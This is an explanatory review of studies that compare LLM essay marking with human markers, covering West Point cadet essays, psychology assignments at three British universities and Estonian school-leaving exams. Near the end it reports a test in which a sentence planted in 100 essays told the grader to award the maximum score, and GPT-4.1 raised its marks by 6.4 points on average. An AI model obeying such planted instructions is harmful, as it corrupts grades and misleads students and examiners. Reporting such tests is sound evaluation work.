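Giving ChatGPT human marks reduced its offset from about +7 to between +2 and +4. Adding the lecturers' written feedback did not reduce it further, and GPT-4o's offset was higher with the feedback (+5.2) than with the marks alone. On individual criteria, ChatGPT's averages were still up to 8.6 marks above the lecturers'. Kay and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent. The simplest way to get GPT-4o's average close to the lecturers' was to start a new chat for each essay and provide no human marks.

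### Psychology essays at West Point

GPT-4o also came close to the human average in *Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024). The study used 186 essays by first-year cadets in an introductory psychology course at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets used theories from the course to discuss a romantic relationship they had observed. Eight instructors met to agree on standards, then marked the essays out of 100. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o then marked each essay in a separate chat, using the same rubric.

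The instructors' marks averaged 83.8 and ChatGPT 3.5's averaged 87.5, which is 3.6 higher. GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from the instructors', but only because it marked some sections higher than they did and others lower, and these differences largely cancelled out.

| Section | Points | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10 | lower | lower |
| Analysis | 25 | no clear difference | lower |
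| Reflection | 25 | higher | no clear difference |
| Application | 25 | no clear difference | lower |
| Writing | 15 | higher | higher |

Both versions graded the writing generously, whereas LLMs marking American school essays mostly graded language harshly. The cadets may have made fewer mistakes than the school students, or their instructors may have been stricter about mistakes than school raters are.

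On individual essays, GPT-4o's mark differed from the instructor's by up to 27 points in one direction and nearly 26 in the other. To see whether the gap varied with quality, Wetzler and colleagues sorted the essays by the average of the two marks. GPT-4o was 4.0 points too generous in the bottom quarter and 4.7 too harsh in the top quarter. ChatGPT 3.5 also favoured weaker essays, though it was lenient overall.

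This trend is weaker evidence of compression than it seems. Sorting essays by the average of two marks produces such a trend whenever the marks' spreads differ, and random errors widen the spread of the instructors' marks. The study has only one human mark per essay, so it can't separate the effect of these errors from real compression.

### How the offset depends on the class

Fifty essays are enough to estimate the average difference between ChatGPT's marks and the lecturers' reasonably well. With new chats, the margin of error was about two marks either way. The original markers came from a pool of more than 100 academics, according to Rutherford and colleagues, so one strict or generous lecturer is unlikely to have moved the average far. The sample is much less informative about very weak and very strong work, since few essays were at either extreme. The essays also came from one assignment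 with one rubric, and other LLMs marked psychology assignments at three British universities lower than the lecturers did.

When the slope is flat, the offset depends almost entirely on how good the class is. If GPT-4o kept the slope of 0.038 and its average in each kind of chat, its offset in other classes would be roughly as follows.

| Lecturers' average | Offset, new chats | Offset, one long chat |
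|---|---|---|
| 55 | +12 | +18 |
| 60 | +7 | +13 |
| 66 | +1 | +7 |
| 70 | −3 | +3 |
| 75 | −7 | −1 |

The new chats look accurate in this study largely because the lecturers' average happened to be close to ChatGPT's usual mark. The researchers also picked the essays to cover a wide range, so the average gap between ChatGPT's marks and the lecturers' could be different across all 450 submissions.

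ChatGPT's usual mark seems to come partly from the rubric. The one Rutherford and colleagues describe uses 62, 65 and 68 for "good" work and 72, 75 and 78 for "excellent" work. A model that rated nearly every essay "good" would average about 65, close to both the lecturers' average and ChatGPT's in the new chats. In the long chats, ChatGPT's average rose to the bottom of the "excellent" range. GPT-4o's average at West Point was similar to the instructors' average of nearly 84, so the usual mark isn't the same everywhere. The prompt there named the academy and the course, which may have indicated what marks were typical.

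Two other researchers on the bioscience study, Francis and Shore, also compared AI and human marks for much weaker essays. In *Does GenAI Write Good Science, and Does It Know Whether It Can?*, they had chatbots write 45 essays on first-year bioscience topics. Three final-year students marked them using the department's rubric, and AI models marked them using a simplified version.

| Essays written by | Students' average | AI markers' average | Offset |
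|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 41 | 68 | +27 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 44 | 68 | +24 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 46 | 68 | +22 |

The AI markers' average of 68 is close to what ChatGPT gave real students in the new chats, although human markers gave over 20 marks less. The comparison is not exact, since the AI markers chose a grade band instead of a mark and may favour AI writing. They also missed serious problems with the references, even though many of the essays cited works that did not exist.

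## Psychology assignments at three British universities: marks drawn to the middle

ChatGPT marked above the bioscience lecturers in most tests, but GPT-5.1 marked below them when each essay had its own chat. Corsi and colleagues had three newer models mark psychology assignments one at a time. On average, all three likewise marked below the human markers at all three universities, by between 0.8 and 4.2 marks out of 100. The errors were much larger at the ends of the scale, where the models gave the weakest work about 12 marks too many and the best work about 12 too few. The researchers tried 27 prompts, combined the models and rescaled the marks, but none of this eliminated those errors.

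### The assignments and the offsets

The assignments came from psychology degrees at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. According to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the same project, 125 students volunteered 761 pieces of work they had submitted between 2022 and 2025. The Cambridge work was all examination essays. The other two universities also contributed coursework such as research reports and case studies. Assignments averaged between 1,300 and 1,750 words, depending on the university.

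Staff had given each assignment one official mark and moderated it in the usual way. The universities allow only certain marks; for example, an upper second must be 62, 65 or 68.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each assignment in a separate request, with no scored examples. The researchers used 153 assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

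| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| Average human mark | 67.7 | about 62.5 | 62.9 |
| SD of human marks | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Offset: Claude | −4.2 | −3.4 | −3.7 |
| Offset: Gemini | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Offset: GPT | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Typical error, models combined | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Same degree class, models combined | 63% | 35% | 53% |

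The combined models reduced the typical error by 1.7 marks at Cambridge, 0.7 at Manchester Met and 0.3 at Nottingham, compared with giving every student the university's average mark. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT on their own did slightly worse than the average mark.

Chance variation between attempts explains very little of this. When the models marked 165 of the assignments five times each, Claude and Gemini gave almost identical marks every time. GPT's marks varied by less than one point on average, though 13% of the assignments did not get the same degree class on every attempt.

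Each student contributed about six assignments on average, and assignments by the same student are probably more alike than assignments by different students. The paper's margins of error treat every assignment as independent, so they are likely to be somewhat too narrow.

### Firsts marked down, fails marked up

The offset depended heavily on the human mark.

| Human mark | Average offset |
|---|---|
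| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

For every ten extra marks a human gave, Claude gave an average of 3.0 more, Gemini 2.7 and GPT 2.5. On a line fitted to the three models' combined marks, an assignment that humans gave 75 (a comfortable first) gets about 64, and one they gave 45 (a third) gets about 56. The 30-mark gap between the two assignments shrinks to about 8.

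On the line, the models' marks equal the human marks at about 60. The students averaged about 63, so the models were harsher than the human markers on average. If the same line held for a group averaging 57, the models would be about two marks more generous than the human markers.

However, the line fits individual assignments better than it fits whole universities. It predicts an offset of nearly −6 at Cambridge, but the combined models' offset there was only −2.5. The human and machine averages were both about five marks higher at Cambridge than at Manchester Met. The prompts may explain this, because they named the university and described how many students there got each class of degree. The models could have used this information to set the general level of their marks, without being able to tell which assignments deserved high marks. They may also simply have given better work higher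 marks.

The offset accounts for only a small part of the models' error. The published slopes and errors imply that the combined marks had an SD of about 5.7, against 10.2 for the human marks, and correlated with them at about 0.48. Splitting the mean squared error of about 86 into level, spread and order gives:

| Source of error | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 6 | 7% |
| Narrower spread | 20 | 23% |
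| Different order | 60 | 70% |

The models' biggest weakness was therefore that they disagreed with the human markers about which assignments were better.

### How much of the pattern chance could produce

Because human marks contain chance errors, regression to the mean would produce some of the apparent compression even if the models marked perfectly. Corsi and colleagues found correlations of −0.79 to −0.83 between the models' errors and the human marks. Bland and Altman (1995) show in *Comparing methods of measurement* that such a negative correlation can arise even when neither method is biased. If two unbiased methods have the same spread and correlate with each other at r, the difference between them correlates with the reference method at −√((1 − r) ÷ 2). The lowest correlation that Corsi and colleagues cite between first and second markers on compulsory units of British psychology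 degrees is 0.47, for which the formula gives −0.51. Compared with that, −0.8 looks like clear evidence of compression.

But the formula assumes that the machine's marks are as noisy as the human's. A perfect machine would make no errors, so the gap between its mark and the human's would be the human's chance error with the sign reversed. These gaps would correlate with the human marks at −√(1 − reliability), which is −0.73 when the reliability is 0.47, not far from what the researchers found.

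The slope distinguishes the two explanations better. For each extra human mark, a perfect machine's mark would rise by the reliability, giving a slope of 0.47, while the combined models' slope was 0.27. The next table shows how much of the combined models' shortfall from a slope of 1 a perfect machine would also have had.

| Reliability of human marks | Perfect machine's slope | Share of the gap due to chance errors |
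|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 38% |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 10% |

These three reliabilities come from older studies of British markers. Whichever one is assumed, the models' marks were flatter than a perfect machine's would be, but this extra flatness could account for most of the gap or only about a quarter of it. Correlations between markers were even lower for optional units, so chance errors could explain more of the gap there. But moderation may have made the official marks more reliable than a single marker's, which would make the lower rows more plausible. Sunkavalli's test for real compression needs a second, independent human mark, and these assignments have only one.

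### Why accuracy differed between the universities

The models did best at Cambridge, but the range of marks explains only about an eighth of the difference between Cambridge and Manchester Met, according to the team's later paper. Nottingham's marks had the narrowest spread. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that when the team published its first results in May, it suspected the models did best at Cambridge because marks there covered the narrowest range.

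The combined models' mean absolute error was 8.3 marks at Manchester Met and 5.2 at Cambridge. The researchers estimated that if the two universities had awarded the same mix of grades, this 3.1-mark difference would shrink by only 0.4. The rest arises because the models were less accurate at Manchester Met on work in the same grade band. For work in the 60s, the mean absolute error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

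The human marks could be part of the reason, since no model could match them all if lecturers on different Manchester Met modules applied different standards. The work at Manchester Met was also more varied. On average, the combined models marked research and laboratory reports 6.0 marks too low but coursework essays only 1.4 too low, and Gemini had no offset on the essays. A department that measured its offset on essays would therefore raise its report marks by too little.

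### Twenty-seven prompts

The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a one-line description of each grade band, or the university's full rubric.
- **Expected marks:** nothing, the share of past work in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

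The Nottingham prompt, for example, stated that about 9% of past submissions had received firsts, 50% upper seconds, 38% lower seconds and 3% thirds. The warning told the model that LLM markers tend to bunch marks in the middle, and that it should use the full scale where the evidence justified it.

The prompt had three parts with three options each, which made 27 prompts, and every model marked all 153 assignments with each prompt. The table shows how each change affected the mean absolute error, averaged over the other parts of the prompt. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

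| Change to the prompt | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the expected grades | −0.46* | −0.48* | +0.01 |
| Add the warning as well | +0.21* | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Full rubric instead of none | +0.06 | +1.26* | +0.02 |

The expected grades made Claude and Gemini more accurate by about half a mark. They didn't make GPT more accurate, and they lowered its marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average. The warning didn't help any of the models. It lowered Claude's marks by another 0.3 and GPT's by 0.2.

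One likely reason the warning failed is that telling a model to mark more boldly doesn't help it identify which assignments are exceptional and deserve marks at the top of the scale. A model that marks each assignment in a separate request also has no access to its other marks, so it can't check whether they are bunching.

The choice of final prompts may also have favoured compression, because the researchers picked the prompt with the lowest typical error for each model. If a marker's correlation with the human marks is fixed at r, the typical error is lowest when the marker's SD is r times the human SD. With a correlation of 0.48, that means 48% of the human spread, and the combined marks had slightly more, at 56%. Trained scorers compress their marks for the same reason. Corsi and colleagues argue correctly that typical error penalises large errors at the extremes most heavily, but it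 penalises extreme marks that turn out to be wrong just as heavily.

GPT's final prompt, which included both the expected grades and the warning, had a typical error of 8.76 marks on the 153 assignments. The same prompt without either had almost the same error, 8.86 marks. Since both additions tended to lower GPT's marks, leaving them out might have brought its offset about one mark closer to zero.

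Giving the models the full rubric did not help here, but Kucia and colleagues found that it brought every model closer to the raters on American essays that received a single overall mark. University rubrics may add less because, like the one in the bioscience study, they rely on general words. Cambridge's condensed version, for instance, describes a first as showing "excellent range and command of material".

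No prompt was best at all the universities. The prompt chosen for Gemini, which contained no rubric, ranked first of 27 at Manchester Met but 18th at Cambridge, where the best prompt included the full rubric. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 27 Cambridge assignments. The choice of prompt mattered most for Gemini, whose typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, and hardly at all for GPT, whose error ranged from 8.8 to 9.5.

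The researchers left out scored examples to test what general-purpose models can do without local training. Including them might have reduced the compression. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) compared six ways of prompting an LLM to score school essays, and all six produced too many marks of 2, in the middle of the scale. The marks came closest to the human distribution when the prompt combined scored examples with guidance based on evidence-centred design, a method for specifying which features of an answer count as evidence of a skill.

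### Why three models were hardly better than one

Averaging several markers improves accuracy if their errors cancel out. The usual formula for the typical error of k markers, leaving any offset aside, is

error of the average = error of one marker × √((1 + (k − 1) × c) ÷ k)

where c is the correlation between their errors. Here c was between 0.90 and 0.93. The next table applies the formula to the three models, whose typical error was about 9.2 marks once their offsets are removed.

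| | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One model | 9.2 |
| Three models with independent errors | 5.3 |
| Three models with errors correlating at 0.92 | 8.9 |
| Any number of models with errors correlating at 0.92 | at least 8.8 |

The researchers' weighted average had a typical error of 9.0 without its offset. It was not statistically significantly better than the best single model at any of the universities. Its main advantage is that a university doesn't have to guess which model will suit its work, since the best model differed between universities.

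Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. Slopes of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 average to 0.27, and three negative offsets average to a negative offset. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, cite an earlier finding that combining LLMs isn't enough on its own, but that pairing two with opposite biases helps. No two of these three models had opposite biases.

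Part of the correlation arises because the researchers compared every model with the same human mark. If a lecturer marked an assignment ten marks too high, all three models would seem to mark it too low. When Corsi and colleagues controlled for the human mark, the correlations were still between 0.74 and 0.78, so the models largely agreed on which of two assignments with the same human mark was better.

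Corsi and colleagues treat this as evidence of shared errors, but the models could also have agreed because they picked up real differences that the human mark missed. Three models that marked such assignments perfectly would agree completely, so the remaining correlation between their "errors" would be 1. The correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 explain why averaging didn't help, but they don't show how often the models were wrong and the lecturer right.

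Essays with several human marks provide better evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLMs and a cheaper classifier on several collections, including ELLIPSE, the essays by learners of English. On ELLIPSE, the four models agreed with one another at an average QWK of 0.38, but with the human marks at only 0.18. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy human marks or a common offset could cause such a gap. But each human rater agreed with the others at 0.50, so noise in the human marks can't fully explain it.

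Combining models has shown similar limits on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in a pair relate. Together they provided only about as much information as two or three independent judges, and they did not meaningfully outperform the best single model. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that averaging five judges was better than using one, but where the models share a standard that differs from people's, adding more models only brings the average closer to the models' standard. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer.

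Agreement between models is a poor guide to which marks a university can trust. The three models agreed most closely at Manchester Met, where they were least accurate, although the wider range of work there would raise their agreement anyway. The models' confidence ratings were no better as a guide. Higher confidence was never associated with smaller errors, and for Gemini and GPT it was associated with slightly larger ones. Confidence averaged 60 out of 100 for Claude, 77 for GPT and 88 for Gemini, and varied little between assignments.

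### Adding a constant and stretching the scale

The researchers then tried two corrections, which they worked out on the 153 assignments and applied unchanged to the other 608. The first adds a constant to every mark, much as Sunkavalli did with anchor essays. The second moves and stretches the marks until their average and SD match those of the human marks. The results for Claude, the most severe model, were:

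| Correction | QWK | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 7.4 |
| Add 3.9 marks | 0.46 | 6.7 |
| Match the human average and spread | 0.49 | 7.6 |

Adding 3.9 marks to Claude's scores removed nearly all of their offset and improved both measures. Adding a separate constant to GPT's scores reduced their mean absolute error by about 0.4 marks. Gemini's scores had little offset to remove and showed no reliable gain.

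Stretching raised QWK again but left Claude's marks further from the human marks than they were before any correction. QWK tends to be higher when the two sets of marks have a similar spread. Once their averages and SDs match, QWK roughly equals the correlation, and stretching can't raise it any higher because stretching doesn't change the order of the marks.

Stretching the marks makes the average error worse because a mark's distance from the middle comes partly from the assignment's quality and partly from the model's misjudgements, and stretching enlarges both by the same factor. Suppose a model gives two equally good assignments 62 and 68, both upper seconds. The combined marks averaged about 61, and correcting them would mean stretching them by a factor of about 1.8 and raising the average to 63. The two assignments would then get about 65 and 76, giving one student an undeserved first.

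Real differences grow too, but they start out much smaller. A difference of ten human marks corresponded to 2.7 machine marks before the stretch and would correspond to about 4.9 afterwards, still less than half the true difference. Without the offset, the squared error would rise from about 80 to 107, compared with about 104 if every assignment received the average human mark. In general, when the correlation is below 0.5, stretched marks are less accurate by this measure than giving every assignment the average human mark.

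The stretch that minimises squared error is the correlation times the stretch that matches the spread. The paper gives the spread-matching stretch for each university's combined marks, and its rank correlations give a rough estimate of the correlation.

| University | Stretch to match the spread | Stretch to minimise squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 2.11 | about 1.4 |
| Manchester Met | 1.91 | about 0.7 |
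| Nottingham | 1.42 | about 0.7 |

A factor below 1 means that the marks should move closer together. By this estimate, the models' marks were too close together at Cambridge, where the models ranked assignments fairly well and a moderate stretch would have made their marks more accurate. At Manchester Met and Nottingham, the marks were already too spread out given how well the models ranked the work. Someone who has only a machine mark from either of these two universities would do best to add the offset and then move the mark slightly towards the average, even though the machine's marks look compressed.

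### What the language of an assignment predicts

To find out what the models rewarded, the researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity and number of spelling mistakes. Many of these overlap, so the researchers condensed them into six components. They then used these components, and the university each assignment came from, to predict the human marks and the combined machine marks. Together, these predictors explained 38.5% of the variance in the machine marks but 11.1% in the human marks. In its announcement of the earlier report, the University of Cambridge said that the models reward "style over substance".

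The percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because they are shares of very different totals. Human marks varied much more than machine marks, as the approximate SDs in the next table show.

| | Human marks | Machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| All variation (SD) | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Variation that language and university predict (SD) | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Remaining variation (SD) | 9.6 | 4.5 |
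| Share of variance predicted | 11.1% | 38.5% |

Language and university together accounted for almost the same amount of variation in human and machine marks. They explained a smaller percentage of the variation in human marks because the remaining variation was more than twice as large there. Some of that remainder presumably reflects judgements about argument and evidence that the 33 features don't capture, and some is chance error. Adding random numbers to every mark would also lower the percentage, so a low percentage doesn't by itself show that a marker paid more attention to substance.

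Averaging the three models' marks also inflates their percentage slightly, because it cancels some of their individual errors. The percentage for single models was between 32% and 37%. Judging by the averages, the university accounts for roughly 12% of the variance in the combined marks and 4% in the human marks. That part may have nothing to do with language, since the prompts included the university's name and the grades to expect.

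To make the effects of individual components easier to compare, the table shows how many marks higher an assignment scores when it is one SD higher on a component, according to the published regressions.

| Component | Human marks | Machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| Richness of vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Complexity of sentences | 0.0 | +0.9 |

Human markers rewarded longer, more informative work at least as much as the models did, and the models rewarded a rich vocabulary slightly more than the human markers did. Neither difference is large. Sentence complexity predicted the marks of all three models but not those of the human markers, and this finding best supports the claim that the models reward style over substance.

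Even for complex sentences, the evidence that the models and lecturers marked differently is weaker than it first appears. The effect on the machine marks is less than one mark, and the estimated effect on the lecturers' marks is zero, give or take about 0.8, so the lecturers may have rewarded complex sentences nearly as much. The regressions also can't show that the models responded to the sentences themselves, because students who write complex sentences may also make more sophisticated arguments.

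## Estonia's national examination essays: machine scores within the human range

Two official raters marked every essay in an Estonian study, so the researchers could check whether a machine's score fell between the two. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, conclude that LLMs score about as accurately as human raters, "always staying within the human score range". But in their results, between 36% and 68% of total scores fell within that range, depending on the model and the exam. The average offsets ranged from nearly four points too low to nearly five too high on a 27-point scale.

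### The essays and the rubric

Estonian students write an essay in their final exams for basic school (grade 9) and upper secondary school (grade 12). Karjus and colleagues used essays from a 2024 trial of computer-based exams. In grade 9, 781 students wrote about 200 words on teenagers' eating habits, and in grade 12, 764 students wrote about 400 words on one of four topics. The researchers call these students two full national cohorts, but 7,672 students took the official grade 12 exam that year. Nearly 6,700 students took an Estonian trial exam in 2024, according to ERR News' *Estonia's trial e-exams to prep schools for full online rollout*. The trial marks didn't count, and a few students wrote only a title or a poem. The researchers kept these texts.

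The rubric has nine categories, each worth 0 to 3 points. Four cover content: title and introduction, use of source texts, argument, and conclusion. Two cover vocabulary and syntax, and three cover punctuation, spelling and word forms, and formatting. Some criteria are concrete. For punctuation, a ninth-grader gets 3 points with up to two errors, 2 with three or four, 1 with five or six, and 0 with more. Other criteria depend on taste, such as whether a title is captivating.

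Five LLMs marked the grade 9 essays and two marked the grade 12 essays. The prompts included no scored examples. Each category was scored in a separate request containing only that category's criteria, and the models gave brief reasons before the score.

### Close to the raters in grade 9, generous in grade 12

| Grader | Average, out of 27 | Offset | Mean absolute error | Within human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
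| *Grade 9:* human raters | 16.08 | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.42 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.97 | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.79 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 16.54 | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 16.08 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| *Grade 12:* human raters | 13.92 | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.65 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.60 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, told to be stricter | 18.19 | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

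(The paper's text gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's offset as −0.36, apparently a misprint for the −3.66 in its table.)

In grade 9, o4-mini and GPT-4o scored very close to the raters' average. In grade 12, GPT-4.1 was too generous by an average of 17% of the scale. Its mean absolute error was only 0.3 points larger than this average excess, so it must have marked the great majority of essays above the raters' average.

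Two models marked both sets of essays, and their offsets rose by similar amounts from grade 9 to grade 12, 3.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of this rise came from the raters, whose average was 2.2 points lower in grade 12, while the models' averages were 0.7 to 0.8 points higher. The raters probably expected more of the older students. The grade 12 rubric allows fewer errors for the same score and requires two examples from the source texts instead of one. The models received these stricter criteria too, but their marks didn't fall. On American essays, telling models the student's grade level also made little difference to most models' marks.

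The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 20 grade 12 essays, using the rubric as guidance, and then mark them with the stricter prompt. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The two human raters together gave full marks only nine times across 764 student essays. But no human marked the machine-written essays, so they may have deserved their scores.

### Results by category

Karjus and colleagues report only the size of the errors in each category, not their direction. GPT-4.1's offset of +4.68 in grade 12 averages about half a point per category, but most of it could have come from a few categories. The figures therefore can't show whether the models were harsher on spelling than on ideas, as they often were with American essays.

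In grade 9, nearly all the average errors were below one point, and no model was best in every category. On vocabulary, the models' errors were close in size to the differences between human raters, partly because the raters differed a good deal.

The study's comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it measures human disagreement as the distance between one rater's score and the average of both raters' scores, which includes that rater's own. If one rater gives 1 and the other gives 2, each is only half a point from the average. A third rater's score, like a model's, would not be part of that average. If all three raters made independent errors of the same typical size, the third would typically be √3, or about 1.7, times as far from the average as the first two. A model with an error 1.7 times the human figure might therefore agree with the raters as well as another human would.

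The researchers also trained statistical models for the five categories covering language and formatting. They measured 108 features of each essay, such as vocabulary variety and the number of corrections software made, and fitted regressions to predict the average of the two raters' scores. The table shows how often the predictions fell between the two raters' scores, and how strongly the best single feature correlated with the score, ignoring the sign.

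| Category | Within human range: grade 9 / 12 | Strongest correlation: grade 9 / 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 70% / 68% | 0.42 / 0.43 |
| Syntax | 66% / 64% | 0.46 / 0.34 |
| Punctuation | 64% / 62% | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Spelling and word forms | 55% / 51% | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Formatting | 56% / 61% | 0.37 / 0.26 |

The statistical models clearly beat the LLMs on punctuation, spelling and formatting, especially in grade 12, and did about as well or slightly better on vocabulary and syntax. For punctuation they needed only three features, chiefly the number of missing punctuation marks that the correction software had added. That software was a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to correct Estonian, so the more accurate method also relied on a language model, but to correct the essays rather than score them.

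Part of the regressions' advantage comes from the set-up. They could predict 1.5 when the raters gave 1 and 2, while an LLM had to choose a whole number and would be at least half a point off. The researchers also picked the best regressions using the same essays they report results on. They still think the gap in the three correctness categories is too large for the decimals alone to explain. Because trained scorers learn their raters' average, the regressions should also have small offsets, though the researchers don't report them.

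A small error doesn't always mean that a model can tell good work from bad. The regressions' error for formatting was only about 0.4 points, among the lowest, although no single feature predicted the score well. Formatting scores probably varied little, so a guess near the average was seldom far off. The same doubt applies to the LLMs' totals, because the paper doesn't report their correlations with the raters' totals or compare the models with a grader that gives every essay the average mark. At two of the three British universities, LLMs barely beat such a grader.

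### What the human range can and can't show

Karjus and colleagues built the human range by taking the lower and the higher of the two raters' scores in each of the nine categories, then adding up the lower scores and the higher scores separately. The range is therefore wider than the gap between the raters' totals whenever each rater gave the higher score in at least one category.

Suppose both raters give 2 points in three categories. In three others the first gives 2 and the second 1, and in the last three the first gives 1 and the second 2. Both totals are 15, but adding up the lower and the higher score in each category gives a range of 12 to 18. A machine total of 18 would count as within the human range, although it is 3 points above both raters' totals.

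The range is also widest where the raters are least reliable. The largest disagreement in the data was over a simple but mostly correct text that one rater gave 19 points and the other gave 0. Any machine score from 0 to 19 would have fallen within that essay's range.

A machine whose scores always fall within the human range can still be lenient or severe. The next example uses the raters' totals as the range, which is the stricter test.

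| | Rater A | Rater B | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Essay 2 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| Essay 3 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Essay 4 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Offset | | | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Within range | | | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Machine 1 always gives the higher of the two human scores and Machine 2 the lower. They differ by four points on every essay, yet both always score within the human range. Neither human is generous or strict overall, because each is sometimes the higher marker and sometimes the lower. On average, Machine 3 scores no higher or lower than the humans, but its scores are never within their range.

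The grade 9 results were similar. Scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 fell within the human range almost equally often, 61% and 64% of the time, but their average scores were 2.8 points apart.

A score within the range could have come from the two raters' category scores, which is some reassurance for an individual student. But to judge a figure like 68%, we'd need to know how often a third human rater's score would fall within the range. If raters' errors in the nine categories were independent and about equally large, a third rater with the same standard would be within it roughly 80% of the time. If each rater were instead equally strict or generous in every category, the figure would be only about a third, because each of three similar raters is equally likely to be in the middle. The LLMs' results lie between these extremes, so they could be better or worse than a human's. Having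 a third rater mark about a hundred of the essays would show which.

### Possible reasons for the small offsets

The choice of model is the only explanation the study tests well. In grade 9, five models marked the same essays with the same prompts, and their average scores differed by up to 5.4 points, or 20% of the scale. The researchers would have found LLMs severe if they had used only Gemini 1.5 Pro, and lenient if they had used only GPT-4.1.

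The detailed rubric may have helped, but every model had it, so the study can't show whether it did. Full rubrics didn't help in the British study, where the criteria were vaguer. But the most concrete Estonian criteria are those for counting errors, and the LLMs compared worst with the statistical models in those categories.

Scoring one category at a time may have kept the criteria from interfering with one another, which Kucia and colleagues suspected was a problem when models scored several traits at once. The Estonian study didn't test this by requesting all nine scores together. Separate criteria don't guarantee a small offset, though. Seßler (2025) also had LLMs score essays on several criteria and found that they tended to overrate them.

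The study can't isolate the effect of trained raters either. Averaging two raters' marks removes some of the chance error, which makes any machine look more accurate than it would against a single mark. But the raters in Estonia's official exam disagree fairly often. In 2024, 8.5% of the grade 12 essays needed a third rater because the first two scores differed by more than 30%, and 60% of the 96 appeals that year led to a higher mark. Students choose whether to appeal, so the second figure is weak evidence about the typical essay.

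The wording of the prompts is harder to rule out. The grade 9 prompts told the models not to be too harsh on punctuation, spelling and formatting. LLMs had been especially strict about language errors in American essays, so this advice could have removed a real offset toward strictness. The researchers report that they did not refine the prompts through repeated testing, but the paper includes no test without the advice. The published grade 12 prompts omit it, yet the models were more generous there. The only direct test of wording was the stricter grade 12 prompt, which removed less than a tenth of GPT-4.1's offset.

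### Keeping humans in charge of the final mark

Karjus and colleagues propose that examiners first mark a set of essays by hand, then use those marks to choose the best model for each category, judging by accuracy and bias. For instance, an LLM might score the argument while a statistical model scores the punctuation. The chosen models would then mark the incoming essays, with a statistical correction if needed, and humans would review the results and decide the final marks. The researchers rule out fully automated grading of these exams because the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight.

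In one version of the plan, a machine replaces one of the two raters and a human moderator settles large disagreements. In the other, the machine marks first and directs human raters to borderline or disputed essays.

Correcting the offset matters a great deal in the first version, because the official grade 12 mark is currently the average of two raters' scores. If GPT-4.1 replaced one of them without correction, its offset of +4.68 would raise the average mark by about 2.3 points out of 27. This would rarely trigger the third-rater rule if the 30% refers to the maximum score, because the two scores would have to differ by more than eight points.

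Human review would also help against cheating. When the researchers added a sentence to 100 of the grade 9 essays telling the grader to award the maximum score, GPT-4.1's marks rose by 6.4 points on average, and by at least 2 on every essay. A human reader would almost certainly notice such a sentence.

Estonia has not decided whether to use AI for marking. Its Education and Youth Board, which runs the exams, wants pilot trials first and says that human graders will remain central, according to ERR News' *Harno*. The first computer-based Estonian exam for grade 9, which the study expected in 2027, is now planned for spring 2028, according to Õpetajate Leht's *E-eksamid on vaid viie kuu kaugusel* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Ministry defends e-exams as teachers question schools' readiness* (2026) reports that Kaja Sarapuu, who heads the Estonian Language Teachers Association, has questioned whether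 computers should assess written work at all.

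## Which explanations fit the cases

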